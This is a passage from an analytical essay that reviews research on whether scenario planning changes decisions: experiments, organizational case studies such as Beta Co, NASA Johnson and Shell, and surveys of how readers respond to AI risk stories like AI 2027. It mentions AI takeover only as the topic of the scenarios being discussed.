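Some of that movement would be reasonable. Phadnis and his co-authors suggest that a scenario helps experts use what they know about an asset to think of new ways it could become a strength or a weakness. In the cost-loss rule's terms, they learn something about the preventable loss, eL. That is worth knowing even if the scenario is unlikely, but the official still has to multiply eL by the probability, p. The freight experiments did not test whether people do that.

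The experts spent a morning discussing their scenario with a facilitator, so an official who reads one alone might be less affected. But *AI 2027* is more dramatic than a brochure about freight is likely to be, which might make its effect stronger.

Telling readers that a scenario is only "plausible" may not stop them from treating it as a forecast. In the standard method of scenario planning, participants name outcomes that are extreme but still plausible. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this step in a controlled experiment about further waves of coronavirus in the UK and the British housing market. They asked each group for extreme values that were either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". People gave similar values for "probable" and "plausible", and more extreme ones for "surprising". A follow-up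 analysis found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The participants were assigning numbers rather than reading stories, so the finding applies to readers of scenarios only if they treat the two words similarly too.

### Confidence in forecasts

The freight experts' average confidence stayed flat, but two experiments with students, summarized by Phadnis and his co-authors, found changes in opposite directions. In a 1993 study, Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as a firm's profit margin or market share and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which means they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts reaching five decades ahead, on subjects such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used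 one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not. Schoemaker's students also chose strategic issues they knew something about, whereas few of Kuhn and Sniezek's undergraduates are likely to have had firm views on murders in Chicago half a century later. A story might make people less confident in opinions they already hold, but lead people without an opinion to form one. That would fit both results, but neither experiment tested it.

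Schoemaker explained the wider ranges by the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, which it can never be. On this account, a story that leads step by step to a market collapse makes the collapse seem more probable, so students stretch their ranges to include it. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, say that they tried a similar experiment and did not reproduce his findings. They count the freight workshops as another failure to replicate. Schoemaker objected to their account of those results, and Derbyshire et al. (2023) answered that they had written only that the freight study "did not replicate" his, not that it found the opposite.

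The freight study is weak evidence on this point in any case, because there is no reason to expect a scenario to shift experts' confidence in a forecast and their confidence in a recommendation in the same direction. An expert can become less sure what freight volumes will be in 30 years and more sure that the port should buy adjoining land, since the land would be useful at any volume.

Wider ranges are an improvement if a person's forecasts were missing too often, but they make the forecasts worse if the ranges were already about right. Researchers would have to compare forecasts with outcomes to tell which is the case, and Kuhn and Sniezek's students were forecasting as far ahead as the 2040s.

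### Framing and old strategies

In the remaining student experiment that Phadnis and his co-authors reviewed, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that using scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as a 90% chance of keeping a contract or a 10% chance of losing it. The students also rated their own decisions as better. The framing result is more useful, because people who have just spent time on a method may well overrate how much it helped them.

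A more recent laboratory study, Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), measured choices directly. People played several rounds of a business simulation in which they could succeed only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and, as a result, more likely to switch to the winning one.

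The exercise worked less well for players who had been very successful with the old strategy. An earlier experiment by Audia and colleagues, which Derbyshire and his co-authors describe in their 2023 paper, helps to explain why. Audia's team gave two groups the same task, but told one that the organization had performed well in the past and the other that it had performed badly. Past success made people slower to see that they needed to change. This result and the freight experts' most confident judgements suggest that scenarios have the least influence on people who have had the least reason to doubt themselves, which would include those running an AI company whose revenue doubles every year.

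Healey and Hodgkinson's study comes closest to measuring a change in decisions, because players who kept the old strategy did worse in the game. But the researchers designed the game so that switching was the right choice. In a real firm the old strategy is sometimes still the best one, and an exercise that makes people more willing to abandon it will then do harm. The players also imagined the futures themselves, which takes more effort than reading someone else's scenario and may have a different effect.

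### Agility, decision styles and profits

Studies inside companies are more realistic than games but have weaker designs. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran scenario projects in four organizations for about four months each. They interviewed staff, built scenarios around each organization's concerns and used the scenarios to test its strategies. Before and after the projects, 42 participants rated how well their organization formed strategies, noticed changes, tested responses and carried them out.

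None of the four ratings changed significantly. The average differences were about a tenth of a point or less on a scale from 0 to 6, with margins of error of roughly a third of a point either way. So the projects probably did not make people think much better of their organizations. The ratings are weak evidence about whether the organizations became quicker to respond, because the final survey took place at the last workshop, before anyone had time to act on the scenarios. There was also no comparison group, so a bad quarter that lowered everyone's ratings at the same time could have hidden an improvement.

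*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016), an earlier study with one of the same researchers, reported very large effects. The researchers surveyed 170 people who took part in scenario projects and 44 who did not. On a five-point scale, the scenario participants' average score for "rational" decision-making fell from 3.78 to 2.71, while their score for "intuitive" decision-making rose from 2.91 to 4.02. They also reported relying more on other people's advice and being less prone to put decisions off or make them on impulse. The comparison group's scores barely changed, except for an increase in the tendency to avoid decisions.

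These figures come from people's descriptions of their own habits. The rational score depends on agreeing with statements such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way", and a few workshops seem unlikely to have changed how people generally make decisions by a full point out of five. Participants may instead have been repeating what the workshops had encouraged them to value. The comparison group were volunteers and started with a rational score of only 2.97, so the two groups differed from the beginning. Bodin and colleagues treat the shift as a benefit because intuition helps people deal with unfamiliar situations, but an organization might not want its managers to become less logical and systematic.

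Profits would be a more persuasive measure. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital. But as Phadnis and his co-authors note, strong firms may simply be more likely to take up scenario planning. A profitable company can more easily spare ten managers for a workshop than one struggling to pay its suppliers. Surveys from around 1980 also found that firms that plan further ahead use scenarios more, and planning further ahead could itself raise profits. Comparing the same firms before and after they adopted scenario planning would be more informative, especially if the first adopters were chosen at random.

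Success stories cannot make up for the missing evidence. The most famous is Shell's quick response to the 1973 oil price shock. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of such cases and calls them extremely weak scientific evidence because they leave out the method's limits and the reasons it works. Successes are also likely to be overrepresented, since companies rarely publicize workshops that led nowhere.

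Controlled tests of whether scenarios change experts' judgements are still scarce. Derbyshire and his co-authors called them "extremely rare" in 2023, although the field had, by one count, 23 ways of creating scenarios. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a journal issue of four articles on scenario planning and describes none of them as a controlled experiment. The articles cover companies' climate reports, the role of intuition, a way of valuing investments and a case from inside NASA.

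### Readers of AI risk stories

The AI experiments closest to this question recruited members of the public or online volunteers, gave most of them something far shorter than *AI 2027*, and asked about beliefs or worries. Tabi Ward led one of the larger ones as an honours thesis. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

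Readers became more concerned after every type of story, but stories about a victim had a larger effect than those with statistics. Readers also found the victim stories more vivid, which statistically explained the difference. The overall rise could partly reflect readers' sense of what the researchers wanted, but that would apply equally to both versions and so would not explain the difference between them. The result is discouraging for decision-makers because the statistics moved people less, even though they are closer to what the cost-loss rule requires.

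Some critics worry that catastrophic scenarios make people care less about harms that AI is already causing. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The title of their paper states their conclusion: *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. This is good evidence about the public's concern, but it is less reassuring about a ministry, where officials may worry about both problems but can't spend the same money on both.

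Other studies mostly show how hard it is to measure a change of mind. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* covers ten surveys of 50 people each. Between 26% and 64% of participants raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction, depending on which media item they had seen. The researchers counted any rise as an effect and treated a fall the same as no change. If half the participants had raised their estimates and half had lowered them by the same amount, this method would have recorded a 50% success rate. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. This result relies on people's own reports of a change of mind, collected minutes after they read material meant to produce one.

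Counterarguments may also undo much of the effect. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Arguments for AI risk raised their estimates by only 1.3% on average, and when the survey included counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answer format (slider, buttons or text box) affected both the estimates and how much they changed. An official who reads a scenario at work will usually hear counterarguments from colleagues within days, so a measurement taken right after reading probably overstates the lasting effect.

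*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment in which 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being the American president, learning that China had made an AI breakthrough, and said how they would respond. This half gave higher estimates, but with about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. Even a larger version of the experiment could not show whether the story or the act of responding to it had changed the estimates, because the same participants did both.

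## How does a story about the future become a reason to act inside an organization?

The organizers of the freight workshops handed each expert a scenario and asked for an opinion. Few organizations have anyone to do that. Before anyone spends money, a director who finds an AI takeover scenario among her papers has to decide whether it is relevant to her, work out how to describe it, and persuade colleagues who have not read it. Researchers have studied these steps mostly through case studies, which suggest what to look for but are a poor basis for estimating how often the steps occur.

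### Noticing and interpreting a warning

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick became known for studying sensemaking, the process by which people work out what an ambiguous event means for them. In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005) describe it as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) describes a sequence in which a flux of experience leads to hunches, then words, then actions, which change the flux again.

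Suppose the operations director of the payroll firm reads *AI 2027*. Most of it makes little impression on her, but one detail leads her to suspect that her firm depends on AI more than she had thought. Someone in purchasing will know how to handle this concern if she calls it "supplier risk", but it may be ignored if she calls it "AI safety", because a payroll firm has no department for that.

What people notice also depends on who they think they are. *Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick) lists identity first among seven properties of sensemaking. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from the Scottish knitwear industry. Scottish firms made less than 5% of the world's knitwear, yet when researchers asked their managers to name serious competitors, they named almost nobody outside Scotland. A director who thinks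 of her firm as a payroll business will probably decide that an AI takeover is a problem for technology companies. She might read the same scenario differently if she thought of her firm as a business that depends on other companies' software.

The last property on Weick's list is that people seek plausible accounts more than accurate ones. They also prefer the account that least disturbs their existing beliefs. Weick cites Diane Vaughan's research on the *Challenger* space shuttle, where repeated anomalies came to seem routine instead of alarming. The least disturbing account of *AI 2027* is that it is another overexcited story about technology, which a busy reader can accept without checking anything.

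People often act first and work out their reasons afterwards. *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) takes as its main example the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Weick argues that people need a strong justification for an action they chose freely, took in public and cannot undo, and that this justification can harden into an assumption nobody examines. The plant's managers had announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report, and people then took safety for granted while it got worse. Management had also chosen to keep the dangerous process secret, partly to avoid alarming people. On the night of the leak, staff switched off the warning siren after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for an hour and a half.

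On this account, an AI company's director who has told investors that her company can contain its systems should find a takeover scenario harder to take seriously than the payroll director does, even though her company has far more influence over whether a takeover happens. But Weick was reconstructing a disaster, and in hindsight one can usually find an earlier commitment that fits. He concedes that he may exaggerate the role of human action, and defends this as a way of finding places to intervene.

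Weick's most useful idea for scenario writers is that people notice the threats they feel able to do something about. If Weick is right, a director who already knows that she could sign a standby contract with another AI supplier is more likely to notice the risk of a supplier shutdown. *AI 2040* recommends actions, but the main ones are for governments and AI companies, so it does little to help a payroll firm notice threats in this way.

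### Leaders, rivals and agendas

A director can fully understand a scenario and still fail to get anyone else to act on it. Schildt, a management researcher at Aalto University, notes that researchers have written little about power in sensemaking. Some older studies help fill this gap.

Dennis Gioia and Kumar Chittipeddi, in *Sensemaking and Sensegiving in Strategic Change Initiation* (1991), followed the new president of a large American public university. The president first formed his own view of where the university should go, then tried to get others to share it, using slogans about joining the top ten public universities, and adjusted as they responded. Gioia and Chittipeddi called his efforts to influence how others saw the change "sensegiving". Their study implies that how the payroll firm's staff interpret a takeover scenario will depend heavily on how the director presents it.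 If she forwards it with "interesting read", they will treat it as entertainment, but if she asks how the firm would pay people after a month without its AI supplier, they will have a problem to work on. The study covers a single leader with unusual authority, and a middle manager who tried the same thing might have little influence.

Sarah Kaplan's *Framing Contests* (2008) deals with organizations where leaders disagree. She spent months inside a communications technology company after the telecoms crash, watching managers argue over what the crash meant and which projects to fund. They tried to win colleagues over to their own interpretation and to establish their credibility. The most skilful tended to get their way, and when no interpretation won, decisions could remain unsettled.

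In the payroll firm, the operations director might use *AI 2027* to argue for a standby contract. The head of product could use the same story to argue for buying more AI now, before competitors do, while the finance director dismisses it as science fiction. Kaplan's account implies that the scenario will support whichever proposal has the most skilful advocate. Whoever brings it to the meeting also takes a risk, because opponents can easily make her look foolish for citing a story about machines killing everyone.

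That risk seems real even with much less alarming material. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a large American transport company whose senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their vision formally.

William Ocasio argues in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) that managers act on the issues that have their attention, and that rules, reporting lines and meetings largely determine which issues those are. A payroll director may read *AI 2027* on a Sunday and find it convincing, but Monday's agenda is about customer complaints. When the risk committee meets a month later, each entry on its register needs an owner and a category, and "AI takeover" has neither, so the committee notes the paper and moves on. If she had read it in April, she could have raised it at the May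 meeting that sets the training budget, but if she read it in June, she would have to wait nearly a year. Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenario planning becomes a lasting capability only when a company links it to its other processes. One of their examples involved training, coordination and a redesign of the company's overall planning system.

Comparing many firms could separate Ocasio's explanation from Kaplan's, which would be hard to do in a single firm. If meetings matter most, firms that receive a scenario just before the budget round should act on it more often than firms that receive it just after. If advocacy matters most, a firm's response should depend little on the date and heavily on the standing of the person who raised the scenario.

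### Four questions about a threat

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann tried to explain why people who can see a danger sometimes stop thinking about it. In their 1970s model, a person facing a serious decision in effect asks four questions in order, moving to the next question after a "yes" or "maybe". A "no" ends the sequence and leads to a characteristic way of coping. Wright and colleagues adapted the model to company strategy.

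| Question | If the answer is no | What the person then does |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we don't change? | Unconflicted adherence, with little stress | Carries on and barely looks for information |
| Are the risks serious if we do change? | Unconflicted change, with little stress | Switches to the new course |
| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | Defensive avoidance, with high stress that then falls | Puts the decision off, passes it to someone else, or talks up the current course |
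| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | Hypervigilance, with severe stress | Searches in a panic |

Someone who answers "yes" or "maybe" to all four questions becomes vigilant: she searches carefully and weighs what she finds. Moderate stress helps in this model, because people who feel no threat don't bother to search, and those who feel trapped avoid the subject to protect themselves from the stress.

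A takeover scenario gives directors strong reason to answer "yes" to the first question, but little reason to answer "yes" to the other two that matter for vigilance. Most organizations can do nothing to prevent a takeover, so their directors have reason to answer "no" to the third. Directors who do see a remedy may think it is too late to try it if the story moves as fast as *AI 2027*. The model therefore implies that the payroll director will wait for the regulator, decide that the matter is one for governments, or tell herself that her firm's AI tools are too simple to be dangerous.

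Some of this avoidance would be sensible, because a payroll firm can't prevent an AI takeover and governments are better placed to try. Janis and Mann's model of how people cope has no separate category for someone who has correctly concluded that a problem belongs to somebody else. The avoidance becomes a mistake when the director extends it to a part of the problem she could deal with, such as how to pay people while an AI supplier is down. A scenario about that month alone might get a "yes" to all four questions.

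### A failure and a success

The best-known attempt to apply the model to scenario planning is Hodgkinson and Wright's *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, a study of a large company they call "Beta Co". They published it partly because popular management books gave the impression that scenario exercises always work. They interviewed the nine members of the senior team, who then took part in a scenario exercise about their own company.

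The managers already knew they were in trouble. One said that if nothing changed, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". They were also afraid of changing, and one called the team "a group of talented amateurs" in the markets they might enter. Several said the decision was up to the board. Others thought their main product had another ten or even twenty years in it, and one suggested that Beta Co might not need to diversify if it came to dominate its existing market.

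Participants in the scenario exercise concluded that new technology would certainly replace their main product eventually, and none of the alternative strategies they devised worked across the futures they had described. The company carried on as before. Wright and colleagues argue that the exercise brought back distress that the managers had superficially relieved by avoiding the subject, which drove them to avoid it again.

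Their own, happier case is a Scottish company that blended and bottled whisky, mostly for two big brands. Before the exercise, its managers mainly wanted to bottle 25% more. At the second workshop, an outsider whom the facilitators had brought in to challenge the managers asked who benefited from the way they worked. "We are being stuffed by our customers", one manager concluded. The company was paying to hold large stocks of bottles, labels and caps and kept rearranging production to suit last-minute orders, flexibility that the managers had thought of as their main advantage.

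At the third workshop, the participants built scenarios and discussed the growing power of distributors. They then proposed to the group's board that the bottler manage supply for the whole group. About 18 months after the exercise, a director confirmed that the bottler had taken on that role. If the exercise caused this, it counts as a decision change in the sense used here. Wright and colleagues do not report whether the new arrangement made more money.

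It is less clear that scenarios were responsible. The manager made the remark about customers in response to the outsider's questions, before the team had built any scenarios. A blunt consultant might have achieved much the same result without describing the future.

To explain why the outcomes differed, Wright and colleagues sorted statements from the interviews before each exercise into the model's categories.

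| What the statement expressed | Beta Co | Whisky bottler |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current strategy is risky | 12% | 23% |
| Keeping it is not risky | 0% | 40% |
| Changing it is risky | 10% | 0% |
| Finding a better strategy is realistic | 0% | 10% |
| Finding a better strategy is unrealistic | 16% | 1% |
| Putting off the choice | 16% | 2% |
| Passing responsibility to others | 6% | 7% |
| Talking up the current strategy | 11% | 4% |
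| Little search for information or planning for surprises | 29% | 13% |

Delay, buck-passing and talking up the strategy together made up 33% of the statements at Beta Co and 13% at the bottler. Wright and colleagues conclude that scenarios work best before managers have recognized a dilemma and begun to avoid it. They recommend using the same interviews to judge in advance whether a team is ready.

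The difference does not extend to buck-passing, which was slightly more common at the bottler. The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgement of what each remark meant. For instance, they classified "The key business issue is getting the efficiency up" as a belief that the current strategy was not risky, but the remark could be read differently. They published all 84 of the bottler's statements so that readers could disagree. Two assistants looked for remarks that the researchers had missed, but they did not sort the statements independently, so nobody knows how close another team's totals would be.

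The model is also loose enough to fit the bottler in two ways. Wright and colleagues call the company's response vigilant in one place and an "unconflicted change" in another. Janis and Mann treat these as different outcomes, because vigilant people, unlike those making an unconflicted change, think change is risky. Nobody at the bottler mentioned a risk in changing, which might by itself explain why they changed so readily.

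Beta Co's choice was not obviously a bad one. Management researchers call its behaviour strategic inertia, which Perini (2024) defines as top managers' failure to reorient a company when outside change has made its position unfit for the future. Such a failure is much easier to recognize afterwards. If the old product had ten good years left and every alternative looked worse, carrying on was defensible. But waiting is worth more when people use the time to learn, and the largest group of statements at Beta Co concerned information the managers had not looked for and events they had not planned for.

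### When a better option existed

The lack of an acceptable alternative may have stopped Beta Co, but *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, by O'Keefe and Wright, describes a company that had one and did no better. In 2005 this manufacturer, called "Alpha-a" in the paper, was planning to raise its output of electronic engine controls from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000. In its prospectus, it assumed that it would end up with 87% of the world market. Meanwhile its main customer kept revising its forecast, which fell from 5,000 units a month at the end of 2004 to 2,700 by the following August.

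The researchers interviewed six directors and circulated a 22-page report of their remarks with the names removed. Every director except the chief executive thought the expansion was risky, and until then they may not have known how many of their colleagues agreed. They did not join forces, and four of the six, including the chief executive, dropped out of the exercise. The remaining two helped build four scenarios, which showed that the expansion was fragile and other options were better. The company kept to its strategy until the customer refused to sign a contract, and it lost about $7 million in deposits on equipment.

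O'Keefe and Wright found in the interviews that directors delayed, passed the buck and talked up the strategy, as Janis and Mann would expect. But they doubt that unconscious coping explains the whole outcome, because the pressure for change was obvious to everyone. The company was selling its most profitable division and reorganizing, and directors feared for their jobs. Two of them soon left and two others were effectively demoted. Keeping quiet may therefore have been a calculated choice. The exercise also stalled before anyone had written a scenario, so the directors were recoiling from each other's opinions and what might follow from them, not from a story about the future.

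The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston had an option to act on but felt no such danger. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership produced three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and other countries. Chermack and colleagues, summarizing a study by González and Heracleous, report that the leaders rejected the outward-looking scenarios at a retreat in 2006. They wrote their own, built around destinations in space, as their plans had always been. Many of them thought private companies would never realistically fly people into space.

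In Janis and Mann's terms, these leaders seem to have answered "no" to the first question because they saw little risk in carrying on. This also fits the finding that past success makes people slower to change. Yet discussion of the integrator idea began at the same retreat and continued afterwards. The centre later formed alliances with industry, created the post of chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary.

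González and Heracleous credit the scenarios with starting this shift, and they may be right. One of them had spent more than three decades inside NASA, which gave access that few researchers get but also meant he was judging events in his own organization. Another possible explanation is that private spaceflight had become real. NASA began paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, and SpaceX carried astronauts to the space station in 2020. Even without the scenarios, a centre might have looked for partners by then. *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility* (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023) describes NASA as a whole moving through three strategic alignments over six decades, so the agency already had a history of gradual change.

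Someone who had checked on Johnson at the end of 2006 would have recorded a failure. Researchers who stop tracking AI scenarios a few months after publication could make the same mistake, but if they wait ten years, they will find it much harder to identify what caused the change.

### Money without new habits

Beta Co's managers did little when they felt threatened, but newspapers in the early years of the internet spent money. *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert's study of those newspapers, distinguishes an organization's reluctance to move resources from its reluctance to change its routines. Fear of losing readers and advertisers got publishers to pay for online editions, but it also led managers to tighten control, experiment less and run the website as a copy of the printed paper. Newspapers did better at changing their routines when they brought in outsiders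 and set up the online business separately, which helped people there see it as an opportunity.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton had similarly argued in 1981 that threatened organizations take in less information, concentrate authority and fall back on what they know. Concentrating authority does harm when the people at the top know less than those below them. Weick cites workers who said that on the night of the Bhopal leak, the shift superintendent, who came from the administrative side, arrived in a panic and asked them what to do.

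This implies that a takeover scenario can produce a response that is easily mistaken for success. A frightened board might quickly approve money for AI risk and give it to the compliance department, which would send every supplier a questionnaire because that is how it handles every other risk. The spending would count as a decision change, but it would not help anyone calculate pay during a shutdown.

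### Does fear without an option cause delay?

Janis and Mann's model gives a clear reason to expect that people will put off decisions when they face a frightening scenario with no feasible response, but the cases provide much weaker support for that expectation.

| Organization | Did managers think the current course was risky? | Was there a better option? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Co | Yes | None that held up across the scenarios | Kept its strategy |
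| Alpha-a | Yes, except the chief executive | Yes, according to the scenarios | Kept its strategy until its customer pulled out |
| Whisky bottler | Divided, but mostly no | Yes | Took on a new role |
| Johnson Space Center | Apparently not | Yes, the integrator role | Rejected it, then adopted parts of it |

Beta Co is the only case in which managers were frightened and had no good option. They were already delaying when the researchers interviewed them, so the scenarios cannot have started the delay. Wright and colleagues' comparison uses only statements from before the exercises, so it can't show whether avoidance increased afterwards. The claim that it did is an inference from the theory. O'Keefe and Wright also note that Beta Co's chief executive had a strong need for control, and that the scenarios may have undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future. The same scenarios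 might have had a different effect under another chief executive.

Alpha-a suggests that adding an option may not solve the problem. Its directors had reason to think that better options existed, and most still walked away. Proposing an option may hurt the person who has to do it, even if the company could carry it out.

The researchers who ran the exercises at Beta Co, Alpha-a and the bottler also wrote the accounts of them, and George Wright was an author of all three. Consultants whose workshop has failed have a reason to attribute the failure to the client's psychology. These researchers did publish failures that most consultants would have kept quiet about. But they fitted the model to events whose outcomes they already knew, and nobody has shown that the interviews can predict which exercises will fail. O'Keefe and Wright asked themselves whether they could have foreseen what happened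 at Alpha-a, and had no clear answer.

Research on individuals suggests a milder version of the claim. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people into changing their behaviour, many of them about health. The messages worked on average, and they worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which frightening people made things worse. Individuals can often change their behaviour without anyone else's approval, so the result may not carry over to companies. Still, it suggests that a scenario without a feasible option is more likely to have a weak effect than to cause additional delay.

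A fairly simple experiment could test whether firms are more likely to act on a frightening scenario when it comes with precautions they can afford. Researchers could send the same scenario to the directors of a few hundred firms and, for a random half, add a page of precautions within the budget of a firm that size. Six months later, they would count what each firm had bought or changed. If the firms that received the extra page had done more, scenario writers would know to include precautions. If neither group had done anything, the obstacle would more likely be the timing of budgets or a finance director who dismisses the scenario as science fiction.

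## Do scenarios fitted to one organization work better than shared ones?

Adding a page of affordable precautions, as in that experiment, fits a scenario to a firm only slightly. The oil company Shell went much further in the 1970s. Its planners began with broad scenarios about the world oil market. They found that most managers did nothing with these, and moved towards scenarios about decisions that particular managers faced.

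Pierre Wack, the French economist who led the planners from 1971 to 1981, told the story in two magazine articles after he retired. He wrote as a practitioner and had more reason than most to believe that the change worked.

### Why Shell's first scenarios left managers with nothing to decide

Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. He didn't know how much natural gas would be available, or whether the government would keep favouring French oil companies. Two outcomes for each question gave him four scenarios. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of the two articles, he recalls that they led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. A manager learns very little from hearing that Shell should expand if the rules loosen and hold back if they don't.

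In London in 1971, Shell's top managers also could find nothing to act on in a set of four scenarios, although the scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range. In one, existing trends continued. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled the tax they took, economic growth halved, or demand shifted towards coal and nuclear power.

Wack did not think the managers feared uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, though, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them a range of outcomes but no basis for judging what would bring about one rather than another.

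The planners therefore studied what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had so much oil that it would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Its government would do better to leave oil in the ground than to bank money that would lose value to inflation. Wack's team concluded that no exporter had both plenty of oil and a great need for the money. Managers could now examine and dispute the reasons for expecting a shortage.

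In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six new scenarios. Three described an oil supply crisis around 1975, and the other three described ways the world might avoid one. The planners wrote the second group largely to show how implausible those ways were. One of them could happen only if oil companies found huge reserves in every major region, exporters pumped oil against their own interests, and no war or accident interrupted supplies. Shell's own explorers put the chance of finding such reserves at only 30% for each region. If there were three regions, for example, and the finds were independent, the chance of succeeding in all three would be 0.3³, or less than 3%.

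Managers clearly enjoyed the presentations, but Wack writes that over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. He does not explain how he counted them, so the fraction is only a rough impression. It is still more believable than most reports of a scenario's influence, because he was admitting that his own work had mostly failed.

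### Fitting the story to the manager

Wack concluded that he should try to change the picture of the world that each manager used when making decisions, instead of trying to produce a good document as he had before. In the 1973 scenarios, the planners treated a disruption as certain and left open only its date, its size and how governments would react.

They also spelled out what it would mean for different parts of Shell. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions in the producing countries, and refining and transport managers that theirs would become a slow-growing industry. A company that built a refinery too early would no longer be able to count on demand catching up within a year or two.

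Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the crisis by five years, the time Shell typically needed to bring a new facility into service, and by 15 years, the time it typically needed to pay one off. A manager could use them to estimate how much the company would regret preparing too soon, which is the cost in the cost-loss rule.

Wack's second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, includes a diagram that takes this further. It shows global scenarios narrowing to specific ones about a project or an issue, which combine with the company's competitive position and strategic vision to produce options. Wack explained the diagram in two paragraphs, and other planners have been interpreting it ever since. According to Future Screening (2015), a blog that summarizes a study of Wack's private papers, one of the study's conclusions is that scenarios are a step towards options and not a product in themselves.

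Wack thought the 1973 scenarios succeeded because they addressed managers' deepest concerns. However, he also writes that the events of that October, when Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, convinced any managers who still had doubts. Oil executives would have taken the crisis seriously by then even without well-fitted scenarios. Because the better scenarios and the crisis arrived in the same year, Shell's history can't show how much the fitting contributed.

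### What other people remember about Shell

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, remembers events differently from some colleagues. Jefferson (2022) writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, says the planners warned during 1972 and early 1973 that the price could reach $10, and puts the actual price in 1975 at $13. On either account, the planners correctly expected the price to rise but underestimated how far.

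Jefferson also gives a reason to doubt that the first scenarios left managers with nothing to act on. He traces Shell's purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, to the scenario work of 1971. The head of planning at the time later recalled that his team's work had "resulted directly" in investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell left the reactor business in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably. If Jefferson is right, a broad scenario did change what Shell decided, though the change probably left the company worse off.

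Jefferson remembers a more successful case from 1975, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because its markets seemed to be recovering. With help from the medium-term scenarios, he persuaded its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. This was a well-fitted use of a scenario because it concerned one business and one pending investment. But a good economist might have made the same argument from the sales figures alone, and Jefferson does not say what the business went on to build.

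As the fit of Shell's scenarios changed, senior leaders also took more ownership of them, according to Schoemaker and Phadnis. They write that the later scenarios had a much deeper effect, even if they were perhaps less farsighted. A manager may pay more attention to a scenario because it concerns her refinery or because her boss helped to write it.

Fitted scenarios didn't always work either. Art Kleiner reports in strategy+business that Shell often seemed to ignore its own scenarios, including warnings that might have spared it some very expensive investments. Shell also built workshops around Wack's later ideas but couldn't make them last. During the dot-com boom, Kleiner helped an internet provider develop four scenarios. One of them, "Gruel", described a future in which investors stopped funding internet companies. It concerned the provider's own survival, and the precautions were simple: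 save cash, spend less and find income quickly. The provider wouldn't dwell on the scenario and later went out of business.

*Tailoring scenario planning to the company culture* (Mason, 2003) suggests that a scenario also has to suit how a company makes decisions. In a company with a dominant leader, for example, managers may debate the scenarios at length and then follow whatever the leader decides. This is plausible, but it rests on a consultant's classification of companies, not on a comparison of results.

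### Imagining that it happens to you

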